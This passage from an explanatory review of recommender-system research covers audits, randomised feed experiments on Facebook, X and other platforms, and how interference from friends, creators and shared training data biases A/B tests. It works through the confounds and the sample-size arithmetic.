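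There is much less evidence for this loop than for the mismatch. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein also told Gault that there may be more right-wing content on X, and the paper says that researchers still need to test the proposed mechanism causally. They could test part of it by having two scripted accounts follow the same people and having only one of them argue with posts. However, those arguments would reach real people, which Pattrn lists among the ethical drawbacks of scripted accounts.

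### Asking Reddit the same question three times

A chatbot or generative search engine may answer the same question differently each time, so auditors have to repeat their queries. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, did this with Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and combines the results into one answer with quotations. They turned real posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 short questions and asked each one three times, about five hours apart. They also collected the 14.68 million comments in the discussions behind the answers.

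Two runs of the same question used exactly the same sources 42% of the time for questions from the ten large communities, and 25% of the time for questions from the ten smaller ones. The wording was usually almost identical when the sources were the same, and almost never when they differed, so nearly all the variation came from the search rather than the writing. An auditor who asked each question only once could easily have mistaken this variation for a difference between topics or communities.

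Other results were stable across the runs. The typical comment that Reddit Answers used had a higher score than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it did not use. The typical used comment also appeared about an hour after the original post, compared with about six hours for the typical unused one. Reddit Answers was more likely to use formal comments than those describing personal experience, and it removed most signs of personal experience from the comments it did use. In a comparison using 1,000 of the questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of those in the answers. "I couldn't sleep for a week on this drug" might become "some people report trouble sleeping", so the reader could no longer tell whether one person or fifty had said so. Two OpenAI models that answered the same questions from the web also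 used few first-person words, though slightly more than Reddit Answers.

This audit tests the link from users' past votes to what the system shows. It assumes that the shortened questions resemble what people type. A causal reading would also require assuming that popular comments weren't simply better answers. Goyal and colleagues compared comments within the same thread and found that the main patterns held after checking for differences in relevance, but they don't claim to show causation. They also didn't study readers. For a feedback loop to form, the system's answers would have to change what people later post or vote for on Reddit, and nobody has measured whether they do.

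### Repeating an audit

Scripted accounts don't change their opinions in response to what they are shown. The climate-sceptic accounts in Pecher and colleagues' audit were just as sceptical on the last day as on the first, whatever TikTok had shown them. Real viewers might have become more convinced or lost interest, and TikTok's recommendations would then have changed too. Even a perfect audit with bots therefore leaves out the part of the feedback that depends on changes in people's opinions.

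Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits and found that the overall findings had changed significantly. TikTok changed so often that the researchers had to rewrite parts of their code during the project. Showing whether a feed is getting better or worse requires at least two audits done the same way.

Ibrahim and colleagues came close to this over 27 weeks. Every week they created 21 new accounts, used the same three states, and chose the starting videos from the same creators. The accounts were always new, so their age can't explain why the feeds became more partisan. But the creators may have posted more partisan videos as the election approached, other users may have changed their behaviour, or TikTok may have changed its algorithm.

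A repeated audit should keep the script, devices, locations and length of each run the same. It should also use the same method to classify content. Language models now do much of this classification and developers often replace them, but auditors can save the old recordings and score both rounds with one model. They also need several runs on the same day to measure chance variation. If runs on the same day typically differ by 8 percentage points, a difference of 10 points between one run in March and one in September is weak evidence of a change. A random sample of new uploads in each round would show whether the supply of content had changed.

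Auditors can also keep some old accounts running alongside the new ones. Suppose new accounts with a standard one-day history receive 10% collapse videos in March and 15% in September, while accounts that have been running since March receive 30% in September. The 15-point gap between old and new accounts in September comes from the old accounts' longer histories. The 5-point rise among new accounts can't come from their histories, which are the same in both months. It could come from retraining on other people's behaviour, a larger supply of collapse videos or an engineer's decision, and auditors can't tell which from scripted accounts alone.

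## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can test whether a feed changes what people think by running randomised experiments on its users. Some have done so with a platform's help. Others have used settings any user can change, or browser extensions that edit the page after the platform has sent it.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and about the other side. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50 points.

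### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 American presidential election, as part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram for three months, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

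The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

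The chronological feed had large effects on what people did and saw. Volunteers with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform each day than those with the algorithm. The chronological group spent 37% more time than the average American user, and the algorithm group spent 73% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% fewer uncivil posts.

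Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. One possible reason is that the changes in content offset each other. If untrustworthy and uncivil posts both make people more hostile, a feed with more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones might leave them about as hostile as before.

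Other experiments during the election also found little effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the proportion of political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but it didn't detectably affect polarization. Showing people about a third less content from like-minded sources didn't change any of the eight attitudes measured. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a trial with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political advertisements for six weeks. The trial found no detectable effects on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

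### Sixty-three emergency changes

Facebook's usual algorithm changed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, and that the study hadn't reported them. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in the period from election day to March 2021.

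The emergency measures may explain part of the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content. In the published results, the algorithmic feed had about 41% less of it than the chronological feed. Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% and did not affect the chronological one. If they were in place throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. If they began on election day, it would have shown about 32% less. These figures are rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge in election rumours may have distorted the 24% estimate.

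The timing of the measures is also unclear. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, covering 12 of the 63 measures. Some demoted low-quality news publishers or posts containing phrases about voter fraud. Meta withdrew several of these in late November or early December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The control group's feed therefore probably changed more than once during the experiment.

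Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science*, which published the paper, nevertheless wrote in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

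Random assignment still makes this a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the emergency algorithm Facebook used that autumn. But most people wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If the emergency version was less polarizing, the experiment would have missed some of the ordinary algorithm's effect. Recalculating the content figures can't show whether this happened, because the researchers have no matching survey of people who used the ordinary algorithm through the same election.

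The political scientist Kevin Munger argues more generally, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, that knowledge from one-off field experiments goes out of date too quickly because online platforms change so fast. In this case, the platform changed before the experiment had finished.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. They paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

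This was really two experiments. Of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, about half switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, about half switched it off. In each case, the other half stayed where they were. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
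| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching off had no statistically significant effects at the usual 5% level. Switching on significantly affected every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization.

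A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The 95% confidence interval for this combined effect is 0.04 to 0.21, so it could be very small or fairly substantial. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable.

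The most important result, the effect of switching on, depends on only a quarter of the sample. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the experiment was too small to compare political groups reliably. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who let the researchers check with a browser extension were on the right one. When people don't use their assigned feed, the effect usually looks smaller, because the two groups' feeds become more alike. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out, but Gauthier and colleagues' checks suggest this doesn't explain the results.

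A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another may differ only by chance. If switching off exactly undid switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. The combined attitude effects add up to about 0.14 s.d. (confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.24), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

### When the algorithm's effects outlast it

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and posts by news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), especially those of activists.

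Following an account also changes the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. For people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they could keep seeing posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced them to, as Marta would with her subscription to the channel about gold.

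Suppose an algorithm raises people's answers to a survey question from 40 to 52 in their first year and then has no further effect. If researchers switch it off for some experienced users, those users and the ones who keep it will both answer 52, so the effect will look like zero. If they switch it on for new users, they will find a rise of 12 points. Both experiments would correctly measure the effect of the switch, but only the second would show that the algorithm had changed people's answers.

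This changes how we should read the 2020 null results. Guess and colleagues' volunteers already used Facebook or Instagram, so the experiment measured the effect of taking the algorithm away from existing users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a similar point with the example of language learners who give up Duolingo for a week. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of content from like-minded sources by only a few points, from 53.7% to 48.1%, presumably because people kept the same friends and groups.

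Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some further support, although quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a larger trial in 2020, people who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but this result missed the preregistered threshold for significance.

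The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because it never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same users. Gauthier and colleagues instead inferred persistence by comparing two groups. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Reweighting the sample to account for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who like to control their feeds might react differently to an algorithm, and the researchers couldn't adjust for that.

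Many of these people had probably used the default algorithm before choosing the chronological feed. If its effects were permanent, we might expect switching it on again to have less effect. Perhaps the algorithm had changed in the meantime, or its effects partly fade. A better test would have some people switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for seven more. Another group could use the algorithm without being able to follow new accounts, which would show how much of the effect depends on following them.

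Facebook may also differ from X, since people's Facebook feeds depend more on whom they know. The X experiment therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm influenced politics before 2020. But it makes the null results from switching that algorithm off much weaker evidence that the algorithm had no such influence.

### Building other feeds with browser extensions

Comparing two feeds that a company already offers can't show what a better feed would do. Tucker and Allen point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that companies rarely help outsiders test one. They were commenting on a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank X's algorithmic feed themselves, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026),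 moving such posts down for ten days reduced affective polarization by about 2.1 points on the feeling thermometer.

Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the text classifiers behind those two, paid for part of this. The five algorithms were:

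- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
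- One added news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

The main sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week during the 2024 election season. On average, the new algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. and the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in American polarization, about 0.6 points a year, which makes the reduction equal to about two and a half years of that rise. A review they cite found that other attempts to reduce polarization achieved an average reduction of 5.4 points, but most were one-off interventions whose effects may not last, while a platform could run a new algorithm indefinitely.

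Participants felt warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own. Both changes narrow the gap, but fewer people would consider the second an improvement. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

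With the changed algorithms, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The result for X is evidence against the common assumption that any change to a company's algorithm must reduce its engagement.

The evidence that these algorithms reduce polarization is encouraging but not conclusive. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If the algorithms affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it appears because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. A chance rise in that group's polarization would have made every algorithm appear to reduce polarization.

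When the researchers last asked about their attitudes, participants had used most of the new feeds for three to four months, less than the six months in the study's description. The algorithms started at different times between early September and October, and the final survey was in mid-January. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though dropout rates were similar across groups.

Stray and colleagues' months-long treatment had a smaller effect than Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day treatment. We might expect the opposite if these effects grew steadily as people and algorithms adapted to each other. But the result isn't good evidence against a feedback loop, because the two teams changed the feeds in different ways. Stray and colleagues' extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones.

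### Hiding toxic posts

Feeds can also change how people behave towards each other. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment with 742 people, recruited mainly through Twitter advertisements. A browser extension recorded their ordinary use for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them, who were not told. It hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. Over six weeks, this removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

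People with the cleaner feeds used the platforms less. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%, and they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites where the extension hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts, which suggests they clicked on material they would rather have avoided.

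The posts and comments that participants wrote also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension didn't hide or edit what they wrote, so they must have changed how they wrote. They may have become kinder, or they may just have seen fewer rude posts to answer, since people often answer rudeness with rudeness. Either way, other people would see their politer posts, so the change could spread.

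This experiment also provides an unusual test of whether platforms adapt. The extension hid posts on the user's own computer, so the platforms didn't know which posts it had hidden, but they could still have responded to participants' changed behaviour by sending them different ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked the posts that the platforms sent before the extension hid any, and found that they were equally toxic on average in both groups. This gave no sign that participants' behaviour had led the platforms to send them less toxic feeds over the six weeks. The comparison couldn't detect any effect of retraining, because 391 people are too few to noticeably change a model trained on data from millions.

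Hiding toxic posts may worsen users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment with 664 people that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Another group lost a similar share of non-toxic posts at random and showed no such change, so missing posts in general can't explain the result.

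The researchers suspect that loneliness, which also increased, caused the harm. Even an angry post tells people what their friends are arguing about, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The result is surprising and needs replication, particularly since Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. However, their study mostly moved or replaced posts rather than hiding toxic ones. The result is also a good reason to measure more than polarization, because hiding toxic content would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had recorded only how hostile people's posts were.

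### What a null result can rule out

The experiments test different parts of the loop:

| Experiment | Run with the platform? | Time before the last measurement of its main outcomes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Yes | 3 months | Whether the feed changes attitudes and engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | No | 7 weeks | The same, and whether new follows change the feed |
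| Piccardi and colleagues | No | 10 days | Whether the feed changes feelings towards the other side |
| Stray and colleagues | No | About 3 to 4 months for attitudes | Whether the feed changes attitudes and engagement |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | No | 6 weeks | Whether the feed changes engagement and posting, and whether platforms respond |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of people's opinions on what they engage with, because a new feed also changes what they can click on. Researchers could test this effect by changing people's opinions outside the feed, perhaps with a newspaper article, and then checking whether they engage with different posts while the feed stays the same.

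The experiments also don't isolate the effect of feedback. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed removed both the algorithm's selection of posts and its adaptation to each user, so a null result might mean that two opposite effects cancelled out.

A null result is most useful when reported with a confidence interval. For partisanship and affective polarization, the effect of switching on X's algorithm has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 s.d. This excludes an effect as large as the one on policy attitudes but includes an effect of 0.027 s.d., the size of the reduction found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though only one found a significant effect on polarization.

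An effect of 0.027 s.d. would move someone from the median to about the 51st percentile. Whether that matters depends on the outcome. A shift that small in voting could decide a very close election, but it is hard to say how a society's politics would change if people liked the other party slightly more. Researchers can make a null result easier to interpret by stating in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval excludes it.

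An experiment's results also depend on which outcome it measures. People's feelings about political parties are often stable over a few weeks, but their views on a recent war or a criminal investigation may change. A feed can also shift opinion without polarizing anyone. If one person's support for a policy goes from 40 to 45 out of 100 and another's from 60 to 65, the gap between them stays at 20. On X, the shift may have been confined to Republicans and independents. If so, they would have moved further from Democrats on those issues while the gap in people's feelings about the parties stayed about the same.

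An experiment's length also limits what a null result can rule out, because a short experiment captures only the first few rounds of a slow feedback loop. Iyer lists this as a limitation of the 2020 study, along with the fact that participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. The study's null result is reasonable evidence that giving individual Facebook users a chronological feed for three months won't do much to reduce polarization. It is much weaker evidence about how years of algorithmic ranking had already affected them, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

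A company could study the effects of those years by giving a random tenth of new users a chronological feed for their first year. It could survey all new users about their policy opinions and feelings about the parties at the start and end of that year, then switch half of each group to the other feed for a second year. If the algorithm's effects persist, the people who lose it in the second year should still differ from those who never had it.

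## Effects that experiments on individuals miss

If a company gave a tenth of its new users a chronological feed for a year, those users would still live among people who had the algorithmic feed. Their friends would talk about posts the algorithm had recommended, and the posts in both feeds would come from creators who wanted to do well with the algorithm. This is called interference, which means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Because of it, the control group doesn't show what life would be like without the system, so comparing the two groups can't measure the effect of the whole system.

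On a platform, interference has at least three causes. Friends influence one another, creators adapt to whatever the ranking rewards, and behaviour from both the treatment and control groups usually trains the same model.

### Friends

Suppose a month of videos about financial collapse directly raises a viewer's estimate of the chance of a crash by 4 points. Suppose also that people talk, so that each person's estimate rises by another half a point for every point by which her friends' estimates rise on average. If everyone gets the videos, then

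rise = 4 + 0.5 × rise

which gives a rise of 8 points.

Now suppose a random half of users get the videos, and everyone has friends in both groups. The average rise across all users is 4 points, so talking to friends adds 2 points for everybody. The viewers' estimates rise by 6 points and the control group's by 2. The experiment measures a difference of 4 points, which is the correct exposure effect but only half the whole-system effect. Using a bigger sample or showing the videos to 1% or 99% of users wouldn't help, because friends influence both groups equally and their effect cancels out.

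Interference can also make an effect look too big. In the bridge example, the first drivers to follow the app saved time, but that saving disappeared once everyone followed it. Because the error can go in either direction, no standard correction can turn the result of an ordinary experiment into a whole-system effect.

Stray and colleagues expect that their re-ranking algorithms would reduce polarization more if platforms adopted them for everyone, partly because of network effects and creators' incentives. That is a reasonable guess, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, participants' own posts became less toxic, which would be the first step in a network effect, but nobody checked whether the people who saw those posts changed too.

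### What creators learn to make

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed persuades the person reading it. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. If this is right, ranking could do serious harm despite the null results from the 2020 Facebook experiment, because volunteers with either feed were reading posts by people who had spent years learning what Facebook rewarded.

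This is an argument about what to measure, and there is still little direct evidence on creators. Some comes from *The Price of Isolation*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Snap, the maker of Snapchat. They randomly assigned creators on a large content platform to groups whose new posts reached audiences of different sizes. Creators whose new posts received 32% less viewing time submitted 2.4% fewer posts than the comparison group, and those whose posts received 46% less submitted 3.6% fewer.

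Creators do respond to exposure, but only slightly. At that rate, losing a tenth of the viewing time on new posts would reduce a creator's output by less than 1%. However, Clementson's claim is about what people post, and these figures measure only how much they post. A creator who switched from recipes to angry posts but produced the same amount would count as unchanged. A more direct experiment would give some creators extra exposure only when they posted something calm, and others only when they posted something angry, then compare what each group posted months later.

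A more ambiguous example comes from the gaming platform Roblox, whose engineers redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed and launched the change in two phases. Zheng and Zhao (2025) report in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that A/B tests before each launch found no significant effect on the main metrics, but that the metrics improved after launch. One explanation they offer is that creators made new thumbnails to suit the format, which few would bother to do while only a small group of users could see it. Another is that the recommender learned from the new clicks. No control group remained after the full launch, so the season or other changes to the product can't be ruled out as causes.

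Even if creators do adapt to a ranking, they may well adapt to a chronological feed too, since they can still see which of their posts get likes and make more of that kind. So the effect of a ranking on supply is the difference between what creators learn with it and what they would learn with the alternative.

Competition between creators can also distort an experiment's results. Suppose a site boosts half of its creators. They gain 10% more views, and the others lose 10% because viewers have limited time. An experiment comparing the two groups would find an advantage of about 20 percentage points, although total viewing hadn't changed. Shen and colleagues cite research at LinkedIn in which competition over shared advertising budgets biased results by up to 230% of the size of the effect.

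### Two groups, one model

Imagine a site that scores the variety of videos on its pages from 0 to 100, and the score is now 60. Engineers test a new ranking that shows the same videos but puts the most popular at the top. This has no direct effect on variety. But people click more on whatever is at the top, so the logs contain more clicks on popular videos, and a model retrained on those logs picks fewer unusual videos for later pages. If everyone had the new ranking, the score would fall to 50.

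The engineers give the new ranking to a random half of users. Both groups share one model, which trains on everyone's logs. Only half of these logs come from the new ranking, so the model shifts about half as far as it would if everyone had the new ranking. The variety score falls to about 55 in both groups, so the measured difference between them is 0. The engineers conclude that the new ranking doesn't affect variety and launch it for everyone, and the score falls by another 5 points.

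| Users with the new ranking | Score with the old ranking | Score with the new ranking | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 90% | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| 50%, with a separate model for each group | 60 | 50 | −10 |

All of the change in this example comes from feedback, and an ordinary A/B test misses it. Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the share of users with a new system in stages and checking whether its measured effect grows. That could reveal many kinds of adaptation, but it would fail here because the measured effect is 0 at every stage. To detect the feedback, the engineers would have to notice that both scores were falling and rule out every other cause.

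*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A video site ranks videos by a weighted sum of how likely a viewer is predicted to finish the video and how long the viewer is predicted to watch. Engineers test a version that gives more weight to watching time, which favours long videos. More long videos then enter the pooled training logs, which changes both predictions and therefore the recommendations in both groups.

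Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Sharing data often benefits one algorithm more than the other. An algorithm that recommends unfamiliar items produces useful data about them, which a competing algorithm can use without the risk of recommending untested items itself. In simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary A/B test overstated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases.

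They also looked for the bias in a real experiment, in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Control countries whose users had tastes more like those in the treated countries saw more engagement with recent content, as we would expect if training data had leaked across borders. But Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence isn't fully rigorous, since it comes from comparing countries before and during the experiment, and similar countries may have followed the same trends anyway.

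A biased test can still be good enough for a company if it identifies the better of two algorithms. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines how data sharing affects that choice, rather than trying to correct the biased estimate. Anyone measuring an effect on society usually also needs to know its size.

### Separating the training data

The obvious remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's logs. In the variety example, this gives the correct difference of 10 points. But each model then learns from less data and may get worse, and the loss in quality will be greater for a small treatment group's model than for a large control group's. A company can make the comparison fairer by using two equal groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but both models will still be worse than the one it would launch.

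*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a live system that chooses advertisements and bids for space to show them. The researchers first ran a new model alone for two days, so that it learned only from its own results and could serve as a reference free of interference. They then ran the old and new models side by side for two days, used the logs to train several versions of the new model, and compared all the models over three more days.

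The reference model paid 19.6 units of local currency per click, compared with 9.7 for the version trained on pooled logs and 10.7 for the version trained only on the new model's own logs. The aim was to reproduce what the new model would do on its own, so the lower prices aren't a success. Oh and colleagues got closer to the reference price, at 20.0, by discarding the old model's logs wherever the old model had bid more than the new one would have.

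These results are only suggestive. They cover one advertiser, and the confidence intervals overlap (13.3 to 32.2 for the reference model and 6.0 to 20.1 for the pooled one). The reference model was also trained on data from different days than the others, so a change in the market could explain part of the gap.

Si proposes keeping all the data but changing how much each record counts. A separate model estimates the probability that a record came from the treatment group. Suppose a test is split evenly between the two groups, and 75% of the records of people watching long videos come from the treatment group. Each of those records then counts 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 times when training the treatment model and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 times when training the control model. If the probabilities are right, each model learns from the mixture of videos that its own group would have produced. Brennan and colleagues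 warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

Companies could also separate the groups in time with a switchback experiment, in which everyone gets the old ranking in some periods and the new one in others. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) describes this design as useful when a treatment disturbs something that all users share. But if the site switches every day and the model trains on the past month's logs, each day's model has learned from both rankings, and the test will again show no difference in variety.

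Staggered retraining would measure the feedback more directly. The company would launch the new ranking everywhere, give each region its own copy of the model, and retrain the copies at randomly chosen times. In the example, a region with a retrained model would eventually have a variety score of 50, while a region still waiting would score 60. But the waiting regions' copies would go out of date, as any frozen model does, and that could also change the variety score.

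### Dividing up the creators

Separate training data won't help with creators, who would still make videos for both groups. To address this, a company can randomly divide creators as well as viewers, and show each group of viewers only the videos made by its own group of creators. Creators whose whole audience has the new ranking then have a reason to adapt to it, at least if the experiment lasts long enough.

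Shen and colleagues measured the effects of this isolation by dividing up a platform without changing its algorithm. They compared two random groups, each with 10% of viewers. One group could see new posts from 70% of creators, and the other from only 10%. The group with fewer creators spent 12.3% less time on new posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. With only 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the drops were 29.8% and 41.8%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, because people watched established content instead.

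A large platform might hope to avoid this loss, since even a tenth of its creators produce an enormous number of posts. Whether it can depends on how rare the best matches between a viewer and a post are. If outstanding matches are rare but much better than ordinary ones, the loss doesn't shrink as the platform grows. In that case it follows

loss = 1 − *p*^(1/*α*)

where *p* is the share of creators that remains, and a smaller *α* means that outstanding matches matter more. From the figures for finished posts, Shen and colleagues estimated an *α* of 9.2. To keep the loss below 5%, each group would then need at least 62% of the creators, which is impossible when two groups have to share them. A limit of 10% would require 38% each. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicted a loss of 32% for the smallest group instead of 41.8%, and the data can't show whether matches really follow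 this pattern.

Both groups in such an experiment lose about the same amount, so the comparison between them can still be fair. But the comparison shows how a ranking performs on a site with fewer good posts than the real one.

### Randomising whole communities

If friends mostly live in the same town or belong to the same online group, researchers can give some whole communities one system and the rest another. In the friends example, the estimates would rise by 8 points in the treated communities and by 0 in the rest, and the difference would be the whole-system effect. This design also helps with creators who have local audiences, and with training data if people's tastes are local. Any links between communities weaken the design, as with the leak between countries that Brennan and colleagues found.

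Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment without the company's help, but open platforms such as Bluesky let researchers change recommenders directly (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026, *Open Platform Field Experiments*).

The main cost is in numbers. For an experiment on individuals with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on polarization of about 0.03 s.d. Detecting an effect that small takes 15.7 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group.

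Asking people the same question before the experiment reduces this number, because researchers can then account for most of the existing differences between people. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, and about 6,300 people per group are enough.

Randomising communities has the opposite effect. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so the 500th person surveyed there adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that lies between communities instead of within them. With *m* people in each community, the requirement grows by a factor of

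1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

For communities of 500 and an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 5.99.

| Design | People needed per group to detect 0.03 s.d. |
|---|---|
| Individuals, with an earlier survey | 6,300 |
| Individuals, without an earlier survey | 17,400 |
| Communities of 500, without an earlier survey | 104,000 |

In the last row, the experiment would need about 209 communities in each group. Surveying more people per community hardly reduces that number. With 5,000 people per community, the experiment would still need about 178 communities, or 890,000 people, in each group.

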